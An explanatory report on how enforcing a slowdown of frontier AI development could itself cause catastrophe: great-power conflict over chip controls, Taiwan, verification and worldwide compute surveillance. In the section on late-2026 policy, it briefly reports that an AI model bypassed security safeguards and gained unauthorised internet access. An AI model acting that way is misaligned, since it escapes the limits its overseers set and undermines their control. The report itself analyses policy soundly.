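# Catastrophic hazards created by enforcing a slowdown of AI development

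## What a slowdown must enforce, and where harm can enter

A slowdown of AI development is any deliberate measure that delays progress in frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. A pause, or moratorium, is a slowdown that halts a defined kind of AI development, with or without an end date. Proposals range from a company postponing one training run by a few weeks to a treaty banning advanced AI worldwide.

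Most of the argument about slowdowns concerns whether the extra time would make AI safer. But someone also has to impose the limits, watch for violations, respond to them and eventually lift the limits, and a failure at any of these tasks could be catastrophic. Two nuclear powers could fight over chips, or someone could keep a monitoring system after it is no longer needed and use it to rule permanently. An enforcement hazard is a chance of catastrophe that exists only because people are imposing, policing or lifting a slowdown. It is distinct from launch risk, the one-off chance that deploying very advanced AI ends in catastrophe, and from background hazard, the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from everything else.

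As of early December 2026, no binding international slowdown appears to exist, so the evidence on enforcement hazards is mostly argument, modelling and analogy with older arms control.

The usual reason for wanting a slowdown is that AI is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to control it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book Bostrom (2026) discusses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and they want nations to enforce a global ban. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing infeasible and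 undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### What a slowdown can restrict

AI chips are the most tangible target. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, the processing these chips do, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The chips sit in buildings and draw power, and a government can limit who buys them or demand to know where they are. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose covers computing infrastructure as well as AI.

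A slowdown can also limit large training runs and leave the chips free for other work. The limit might be a cap on the compute in one run or a level of capability. Amodei prefers a capability limit, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report on his November essay. Under his proposal, which gives no figures, regulators would block a model that passes some threshold of capability without matching gains in safety. OpenAI also wants thresholds, and its *People must remain in control of the future* names perplexity, a statistical measure of how well a model predicts text, as the most promising basis for them, alongside other tests. An inspector can check a compute cap partly from outside, by counting chips and metering electricity, but checking a capability threshold requires access to the model itself, which is what companies and states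 most want to keep secret.

Research is harder to restrict because a better algorithm can be written down in a notebook. Yudkowsky and Soares would still ban research into improved algorithms. A narrower proposal would limit the use of AI to build its own successors. Under Amodei's version, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Diario TI reports that safety work would be exempt, so someone would have to decide what counts as safety work.

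Finally, regulators can delay deployment. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, treats this as a different kind of measure because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. Delaying deployment might still slow rivals, since Chinese developers learn a good deal from released American models, for instance by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

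### Bostrom's three forms of pause

Who imposes the restrictions matters at least as much as what they restrict. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, distinguishes three cases, each requiring a larger enforcement apparatus than the one before.

If one company is ahead of the field when dangerous systems come within reach, it can use some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive because it needs no regulator or inspectors and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But leads are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

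A government moratorium can last longer because it binds every developer in the country, but the state has to define, detect and punish the forbidden activity. Bostrom sees more danger here of bureaucracy, militarisation and a "self-coup", in which a sitting government uses its powers to escape constitutional limits. He also thinks officials who adopt a moratorium on technical grounds can drop it more easily than a government driven by a mass movement against AI. A country could instead permit advanced AI once it meets safety standards. He considers this better in theory, but hard to define precisely enough to apply.

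An international prohibition must also bind states that distrust one another, so it needs verification, meaning the inspections, records and sensors by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Bostrom identifies a dilemma in how strictly to enforce such a ban. If enforcement is tight everywhere, development can continue nowhere, the technology may be abandoned permanently, and the enforcers may gradually move towards global totalitarianism. Under loose enforcement, AI development continues in the least cooperative states and in the secret programmes of signatories. He sketches a more modest arrangement in which the United States and China, equally advanced in AI, both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle. This lowers both risks but provides less time.

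Whether a domestic slowdown is enough therefore depends on how much time is necessary. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. ChinaTalk is more hopeful about the United States acting alone. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not closely follow American ones. On this view, slowing the leader also slows the follower somewhat, and the United States could regulate itself without losing its lead. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a domestic slowdown might keep the lead intact for months and still fall far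 short of the years Lifland wants.

### Where the harms enter

Bostrom lists, in no particular order, 14 ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. Seven could plausibly lead to catastrophe through enforcement, and they arise at different stages of a slowdown. One, the breakdown of an international agreement, covers both cheating and accusations of cheating, so it has two rows in the table.

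| Stage | What happens | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Imposing | The push for a pause advertises AI's strategic importance | Fiercer competition between states |
| Imposing | National security work gets an exemption | AI moves to the military, with more destructive uses, less oversight and a higher risk of coups |
| Watching | Forbidden work moves underground or abroad | Less scrupulous developers reach dangerous systems first |
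| Watching | Parties to an agreement cheat | Covert national programmes |
| Watching | Governments build a strong control apparatus | A more totalitarian future |
| Responding | Countries accuse one another of cheating | Geopolitical conflict |
| Lifting | Hardware and algorithms improve throughout the pause | An abrupt jump in capability when the limits end |
| Lifting | A brief moratorium never ends | Permanent loss of what superintelligence could offer |

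Six of the remaining entries are damaging but not catastrophic in themselves: a pause that comes too early and discredits later ones, regulation that produces paperwork instead of safety, warnings that are ignored and later look foolish, recession, radicalisation, and a backlash from the AI industry. The last remaining entry is that a pause prolongs the world's exposure to existing AI and to unrelated dangers. This hazard is serious, but it is a background hazard that accumulates during any delay, however the delay is enforced.

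Bostrom's list includes a permanent ban, which is a catastrophe only to someone who thinks humanity would forfeit most of its potential by never building superintelligence. Only the entry on accusations concerns the response to a violation. The list omits sabotage and air strikes on data centres, which are the most direct ways for enforcement to start a war.

Supporters of a pause can object that much of such a list describes pauses that failed, because development has not really paused if work continues in secret or chips and algorithms keep improving. In their view, a proper pause would also stop hardware and algorithmic progress, and governments would lift it only once there was broad agreement that proceeding was safe. They can add that the possibility of failure does not show that racing ahead is any safer.

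The last point is right, and it rules out using the list as a free-standing argument for acceleration. The rest of the complaint works only by definition. A government cannot choose a successful pause. It can choose to attempt one, and the attempt has some probability of going wrong. Suppose a pause that works lowers the total risk of catastrophe by *G*, a pause that fails raises it by *H*, and the chance of success is *p*. The attempt reduces risk on balance only if

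*pG* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* / (*G* + *H*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that success would cut the risk by 10 percentage points and failure would add 5. The attempt is then worthwhile if the chance of success exceeds one in three. If failure would add 20 points, the chance must exceed two in three. Supporters can still win the argument by showing that even a failed pause is no worse than no pause, in which case *H* is zero or negative. They must show this for each kind of failure.

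Some of the harms also come with success. A global ban that nobody evades is the kind most likely to leave behind a powerful control apparatus and to become permanent. These harms reduce *G* itself. Bostrom calls the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible" but attaches no probabilities to them, so a planner can use his list to look for possible harms but needs more than the list to decide whether to go ahead.

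### Effective compute and how fast it grows

How much harm a secret project could do, or how large a jump might follow the end of a pause, depends on how quickly the means of building AI improve in the meantime. Counting chips is not enough, because better methods get more out of each chip. Researchers therefore use effective compute, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains in an essay in its Gradient Updates newsletter:

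effective compute = physical training compute × compute efficiency gain.

If a new method reaches the same capability with a tenth of the processing, a developer with the same chips has ten times as much effective compute. Physical compute grows when developers spend more money or when hardware price-performance improves, meaning each dollar buys more operations. If we assume price-performance doubles every two and a half years, it would grow about 1.3x a year, which is small compared with most estimates of progress in software.

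Those software estimates vary widely. For pre-training, the first and most general stage of training, the estimates collected in the Epoch AI essay have error bars that span about 1.1x to 300x a year. Its author's best guess for all stages of training combined is about 10x a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. Some models of self-improving AI have used 3x, which critics consider too low.

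Much of the spread comes from poor data. Companies often do not disclose how much compute they used, and AI systems master the standard tests so quickly that no single test can measure progress for long. One method picks a level of capability and tracks how the compute needed to reach it changes over the years, but each trend rests on only a handful of AI models, and the method has produced figures as absurd as 30,000x a year. Another method fits a statistical model of compute, capability and time, but its results depend heavily on its assumptions. The essay's author once assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given moment. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that relaxing this assumption might reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Most estimates also miss much of the improvement in post-training, the later stage that produces reasoning models.

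Researchers disagree more fundamentally about what the numbers measure. Much of the gain may come from better training data, including synthetic data and distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of the capability of the model it learned from while using about 3 per cent of the compute. Some of the gain may also appear only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to frontier scale gives a total gain of over 20,000x but an annual rate of only 2.23x. The extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude, so it is weak evidence for any exact rate.

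If efficiency gains depend on scaling up, a cap on compute also holds back much of the software progress, but gains that come from better data can continue under the cap. The annual rate of improvement matters just as much, because it compounds. Rates of 3x, 6x, 16x and 60x per year all lie within the published error bars, and over a two-year pause that left software progress untouched, they would multiply efficiency by 9, 36, 256 and 3,600 respectively. The data therefore don't support a single confident figure for the growth of effective compute during a pause.

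### Slowdown policy in late 2026

The slowdowns that exist so far are voluntary and short. In August, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, but noted that there were no formal agreements to pause. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

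Anthropic followed on 30 November, announcing that it had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match its developers' intentions). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable successors. According to Lotz, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

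Outsiders can verify very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. The blogger accepts that there was some delay, because the company's filing for its stock market listing had already disclosed one of more than a month, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, who could in principle check such claims. Developers also have trouble verifying each other's conduct. OpenAI complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether others hold to comparable standards, and both companies now want common rules. Amodei would make them compulsory, as in aviation or pharmaceuticals, with regulators able to block a training run. Such a law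 would move the United States from the first of Bostrom's forms towards a government-imposed slowdown.

Much less exists between governments. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in late September to hold talks on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts side by side. The quoted passages match closely apart from the term for AI, and neither limits what anyone may build. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to take the channel further at a summit on 18 and 19 November. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published shortly before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control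 treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". An investor in the same article asked whether the text would define an incident and who would be responsible for the channel on each side. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised a more worrying case. If AI agents accidentally broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the break-in was not a deliberate attack.

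## Great-power crises over control of AI chips

Most plans for a slowdown that binds several countries rely on controlling AI chips, because outsiders can count and withhold them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) analyses a typical regime, in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory to prevent diversion. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concentrates on training because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so containing a dangerous model once it exists means policing small clusters everywhere.

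This is practical because the supply chain is so narrow. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Three Berkeley professors list these bottlenecks in Mint, along with refined rare earths and high-purity quartz, to support their proposal to stop making chips that can train frontier models and allow only chips that run approved ones. A few factories, the most important in Taiwan, produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and a few suppliers make the memory for them. Barnett thinks it would be considerably easier to track new chips from these factories than to find the ones already sold.

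Most of these chokepoints lie in the United States or in places that depend on it for their security. The main exception is rare earths, where China dominates refining. The United States can therefore restrict China's access to advanced chips far more easily than China can restrict America's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recommends treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. It cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute a model uses and its performance on standard tests. If compute matters that much, a government that loses access to chips has good reason to fear losing power. Unlike enriched uranium, advanced chips also serve hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses, so a cut-off would be hard to present as a narrow security measure.

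### Why a declining state might fight

War is puzzling if leaders are rational, because it destroys things that both sides value, and they could avoid this by dividing the stake roughly as a war would have divided it. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains one way such a bargain can fail even when the two sides agree about their relative strength. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its advantage later, but no higher authority can make it keep the promise. Its rival may then start a preventive war while it still has a good chance of winning. States fight pre-emptive wars for a different reason, to gain the advantage of striking first when a fight may be about to start. Fearon considers preventive motives more common than pre-emptive ones, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918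 began as a preventive war.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) states formally that peaceful bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains after each side receives as much as it could get by fighting.

An example with invented figures shows how this works. Two states divide a stake worth 1 in every period. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war today, and war would destroy a fifth of the stake, so fighting gives it 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per period. If it waits one period, its rival's chance of winning rises to 87.5 per cent. The rival could then secure 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7 by force and would accept nothing less, which leaves 0.3. The most that the rival can credibly offer is therefore the entire stake now and 0.3 in each later period. With a discount factor of 0.95, a payoff one period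 away counts for 95 per cent of the same payoff today, and the declining state compares:

war = 0.4 / (1 − 0.95) = 8

peace = 1 + 0.95 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.7

| Outcome for the declining state | Now | Each later period | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Peace, with no binding promise | 1 at most | 0.3 | 6.7 at most |
| Peace, with an enforceable equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

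Both states would prefer the equal split to war now, because the split is worth 10 to each and war is worth only 8. But once the rival is strong enough to take a 0.7 share, nothing would keep it to 0.5. The declining state can foresee this, so it fights now, even though neither side has misjudged the other or wanted war for its own sake.

In this example, peace is the better choice if war would destroy more than about a quarter of the stake. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, which suggests that nuclear powers should almost never fight for this reason. But if superior AI would let the rival win later without losses, leaving the declining state with nothing, war now would be worthwhile even if it destroyed almost 90 per cent of the stake. The danger therefore depends on whether leaders believe that AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that other states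 could no longer resist or retaliate.

### One-sided controls and frozen leads

If the United States and its allies denied China advanced chips while they went on training larger models, China would be the declining state, partly because of the controls. Washington could promise never to use the resulting power against China's survival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how it might make such a promise believable and identify two difficulties. First, a penalty large enough to deter a broken promise today may look trivial beside what a state with a decisive advantage could gain. Second, intentions can change, because new leaders take office and old ones may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* adds that countries that break treaties usually lose trade and military cooperation, but a state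 with a decisive advantage could ignore those losses. According to the essay, a country that alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain such an advantage.

Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about realistic cases. China's leaders would probably not be certain that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States was about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. In that case, even modest reassurance might keep them from attacking. They might also expect to catch up eventually, so the American promise would need to hold only until then.

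Phasing in the controls may not remove the danger. One model in *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation on bargaining and war, implies that slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause preventive war. A chip embargo shifts power in roughly this way, since the target keeps its existing chips but falls behind as its rivals install newer ones.

If a global cap froze every country at its current level, a weaker state would have no motive for preventive war in Powell's model, because waiting would not reduce what it could win by fighting. It may still resent the arrangement, demand compensation or cheat. This holds only if the freeze covers the things that produce power. Under Barnett's regime, countries could keep running existing AI systems. A country with ten times as many chips as a rival could run ten times as many copies of a model, and might turn that into faster economic growth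 or better weapons, increasing its lead in power even though its lead in models stayed fixed.

The leading state may also consider using force if it fears losing its advantage, either because it is slowing down alone or because it expects its rival to cheat on a joint slowdown. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a study from the American research institute RAND, considers three scenarios for preventive attack in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most mental work. The study judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but relatively higher when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to stop a rival from gaining one. Anyone planning a slowdown therefore has to consider the risk of attack by the leading state as well as by the state that the controls hold back.

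### How likely preventive war is

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons to doubt that either power would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over research that looks harmless. But they think a government might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

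Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more worried in *The Manhattan Trap*, because an attacker might hope to keep the war small. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, and bet that the victim would not answer with a full nuclear strike. In terms of the example, such an attacker believes it can keep the destruction below the level at which war stops being worthwhile. That belief could be wrong, and the nuclear-armed victim would have much influence over how far the war spread.

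Much of the disagreement concerns what AI could do to nuclear deterrence. Fearon contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, even with superintelligence. Leaders who accept this have much less to fear from falling behind, but those who don't could still act on a mistaken fear. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws the same lesson from RAND's work in *Import AI 430* (2025), where he says the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This is a problem for advocates of a slowdown, because governments are unlikely to accept strict limits unless they think AI could transform the balance of power, and that belief also gives them a reason to fight.

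None of these judgements is based on observed cases, because no state has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence. The low estimates seem more plausible while leaders are unsure what AI can do than in a crisis where one side has become convinced of its power.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for a dispute over chips to become a war, because Beijing claims the island and much of the world's advanced chipmaking happens there. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait turns into war. Their argument is about racing, but some forms of slowdown could have the same effect.

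As long as China can buy advanced chips from Taiwan, a war that closed the factories would hurt China along with everyone else. A complete embargo on those chips would leave China with less to lose. If American companies still relied on the factories, a blockade of Taiwan would also set the United States back more than China, and Chinese leaders who feared being left behind might begin to see this as an advantage. China would still have strong reasons to hold back, because its manufacturers use many less advanced Taiwanese chips and a war would disrupt its trade. Capturing the factories would not give it a working industry either, since they need equipment, parts and expertise from companies in countries that would probably stop supplying them.

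A joint slowdown would make Taiwan's chip factories less valuable to capture, but inspectors would have to enter them, and deciding who could authorise the inspections would be a diplomatic problem. Beijing would object to any agreement that treated Taiwan as a sovereign party, and Taipei would object to one that let Beijing sign on its behalf. Negotiators might avoid this problem with an agreement between companies or technical agencies. If they failed, a dispute over inspections could become a dispute over who governs Taiwan.

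The United States and China risked war over Taiwan long before anyone proposed slowing AI, so only the risk added by enforcement counts as an enforcement hazard. No one appears to have measured that added risk. A war would also damage the slowdown itself. As Barnett points out, it would make talks on mutual verification practically impossible and push both countries to build more powerful AI for military use.

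### Retaliation in 2025 and 2026

China has so far responded to American chip controls with economic measures. On 3 December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The licence requirement was mainly a response to President Trump's tariffs, but it showed how much leverage China had. Within weeks, some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines because they could not get magnets.

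The most serious exchange came that autumn. At the end of September, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later, China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and the two governments agreed to suspend their newest measures for about a year, until November 2026.

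The United States also loosened some of its chip controls. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but it reversed that decision in July. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. These decisions count against a prediction in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that bipartisan support would keep the American controls in place for the foreseeable future. The same paper proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which China could regain access to advanced chips by giving verifiable assurances. It concedes that China might see the agreement as hostile, but argues that the agreement would at least offer a way out of the restrictions.

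In these cases, the retaliating government quickly targeted something the other side depended on, and then the two governments bargained. This is mild evidence against the idea that chip controls lead directly to war. It also suggests that a slowdown based on chip controls would be fragile, because a government that needs magnets for its cars and missiles may trade the controls away. The slowdown would then end without anyone having judged that it was safe to speed up AI development.

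The evidence covers only partial controls, though. China could still buy weaker chips, make some of its own, rent computing abroad and obtain smuggled hardware. Its leaders had little reason to think they were about to lose their independence. They would face a very different choice under a complete and lasting embargo imposed when both sides believed superintelligence was near.

### The oil embargo of 1941

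The American oil embargo on Japan is the obvious historical warning. Japan, already at war in China, moved troops into southern Indochina in July 1941. The United States froze Japanese assets, and within days oil sales had stopped completely. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also imposed restrictions. Japan had bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its navy had reserves for perhaps two years at most. Japanese leaders concluded that their position would get worse every month. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor and invaded South-East Asia, where they could seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

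Japan's case looks much like the worked example, in which an embargo causes a state's decline and the state fights before its reserves run out. However, *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states, which, in Fearon's and Powell's models, would keep the peace while they grew stronger. The embargo may have turned Japan from a rising state into a declining one, which would reconcile the two accounts. Japan's war in China, its alliance with Germany and the American demand that it withdraw its troops also mattered, so the case cannot show what an embargo would have done by itself.

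The analogy between oil and chips is weak in several respects. Ships and aircraft can't move without fuel, but a country cut off from new chips keeps its army and existing computers, and has years to negotiate or build substitutes. Japan could capture oil fields, repair them and pump oil, but an invader could not easily run a Taiwanese chip factory. China also has economic leverage that Japan lacked, and both China and the United States now have nuclear weapons. These differences make a sudden war over chips less likely than the events of 1941 suggest. The analogy becomes more worrying if leaders think a rival is only months from a decisive advantage, because they would feel the same time pressure as the Japanese navy did.

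### Whether a mutual halt removes the motive

Supporters of an international slowdown have a good reply to much of this. States fight preventive wars because they expect power to shift, and a halt that binds both sides is supposed to prevent the shift. In the worked example, if the rival's chance of winning stays at 50 per cent, it can secure only 0.4 by fighting and has no reason to abandon an equal split. Peace is then worth 10 to each state and war 8. On this view, one-sided embargoes and unrestricted racing create the danger, and a joint halt would remedy it.

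Katzke and Futerman model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do so. In their illustration, each state receives 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their text implies that a state racing alone gets 2 and the other gets 0, although the printed table reverses these two figures. With those payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* instead models the race as a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Trust alone cannot sustain a halt in that case, so the parties need penalties or other changes to their incentives. Which model fits depends mainly on whether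 leaders think winning the race would benefit the winner or be a disaster for the winner too.

Deciding to attack may require more confidence than deciding not to race. In the example, the rival might be cheating on the halt. If successful cheating would leave the declining state with 0.3 in later periods, peace is better than war as long as the chance of compliance is at least 47 per cent. If it would leave the state with nothing, the required chance rises to 79 per cent. Imperfect inspections could still provide this much assurance, but the more decisive leaders believe AI to be, the less doubt they can tolerate.

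Inspections between enemies have some precedent. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union, despite deep distrust, accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties. Katzke and Futerman think that controls on all military AI would probably fail because the same systems have so many civilian uses, but that a project to build superintelligence would stand out because of its enormous data centres. They acknowledge that such a project could become harder to spot if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use far less compute.

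While two countries negotiate a mutual halt, each may rush to train models or stockpile chips before the limits apply, which briefly makes the shift in power that both fear more likely. The same problem returns as the halt nears its end. If one country has kept more chips, better researchers or a larger electricity supply, its rival can expect to fall behind as soon as the halt is over. If the end date is fixed, the rival also knows how long it has to act. Leaving the date open avoids that deadline, but each side must then trust the other not to leave first.

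## Worldwide surveillance of computing and the risk of permanent control

A country would have to monitor a large share of the world's advanced computing to confirm that a rival is keeping to a mutual halt. That surveillance might outlast the halt, spread to other parts of life and help create a government that nobody can remove.

### What inspectors would have to watch

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Enforcing such an agreement involves tracking new chips from the factory to a known facility, finding the chips people already own, and checking that nobody uses the known chips for forbidden training.

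Tracking new chips is the easiest part, because so few companies make them. Officials would record each chip as it passed through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, forbid transfers to buyers outside the system, and halt production at any factory they could not track. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations.

Inspectors would also need to know what each chip is doing. The proposals combine resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of some declared work to see whether the results match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could declare how its chip-hours were used, and inspectors could then check enough of these declarations to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Most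 of the technology for doing this remotely needs years of development, but physical access can often replace it. A regime set up in a hurry would therefore be more intrusive than one with time to develop better tools.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives an idea of how strict the rules could be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. Its main provisions, listed below, refer to the H100, an Nvidia AI chip released in 2022.

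| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Needs no approval |
| Holding more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances general AI or weakens verification | Forbidden |

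Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on chips would cover many universities and medium-sized companies. The training limit is also below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, so developers could not legally repeat that run.

A research ban requires governments to know what particular people are working on, whereas a chip registry records where machines are. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, and inspectors would treat any unfamiliar method in an approved training run as evidence of secret research. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would keep the surveillance narrow. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only Scher and colleagues' draft and Scher and Thiergart's report include tracking where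 AI researchers work.

### How much of the world's computing is visible

Epoch AI has counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. But the facilities it has identified hold only about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so the remaining chips are not necessarily hidden.

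About 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million chips are attributable to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is a small share of the total but would be enough for dozens of large training runs.

Finding the data centres is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten quote a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts (MW), about what 10,000 H100s need. This is probably an undercount, because it misses some company-owned and Chinese facilities and the industry has grown since. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. AI data centres are hard to identify from electricity records because bitcoin mines, smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also draw steady power.

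Satellites can spot the largest data centres by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s might cover only 2,000 square metres but need a row of cooling towers, which would be unusual for its size. A building with 1,000 chips could use the same air-cooled units as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container that looks ordinary from outside. Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images, and it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample is tiny, and intelligence agencies may do much better, but smaller sites would still not need distinctive cooling equipment.

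These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide. A government could conceal a data centre by burying it or putting it inside a factory, and Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not entirely rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart add that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out one large run together. They therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on finding secret buildings.

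### The shrinking threshold

Inspectors have an advantage only while frontier training needs so many chips. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that needs *C*₀ FLOP today will need

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*

after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use *g* = 3, which is towards the low end of current estimates. A run that needs 10^26 FLOP today would then need 10^26 / 3^5, or about 4 × 10^23, in five years.

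The next table converts this into hardware, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, draws a kilowatt with its supporting equipment, and runs for 100 days.

| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | Large data centre with visible cooling towers |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 10 MW | Near the limit of reliable satellite detection |
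| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1 MW | Building with cooling like a hotel's |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 120 | 0.1 MW | Roughly one shipping container |
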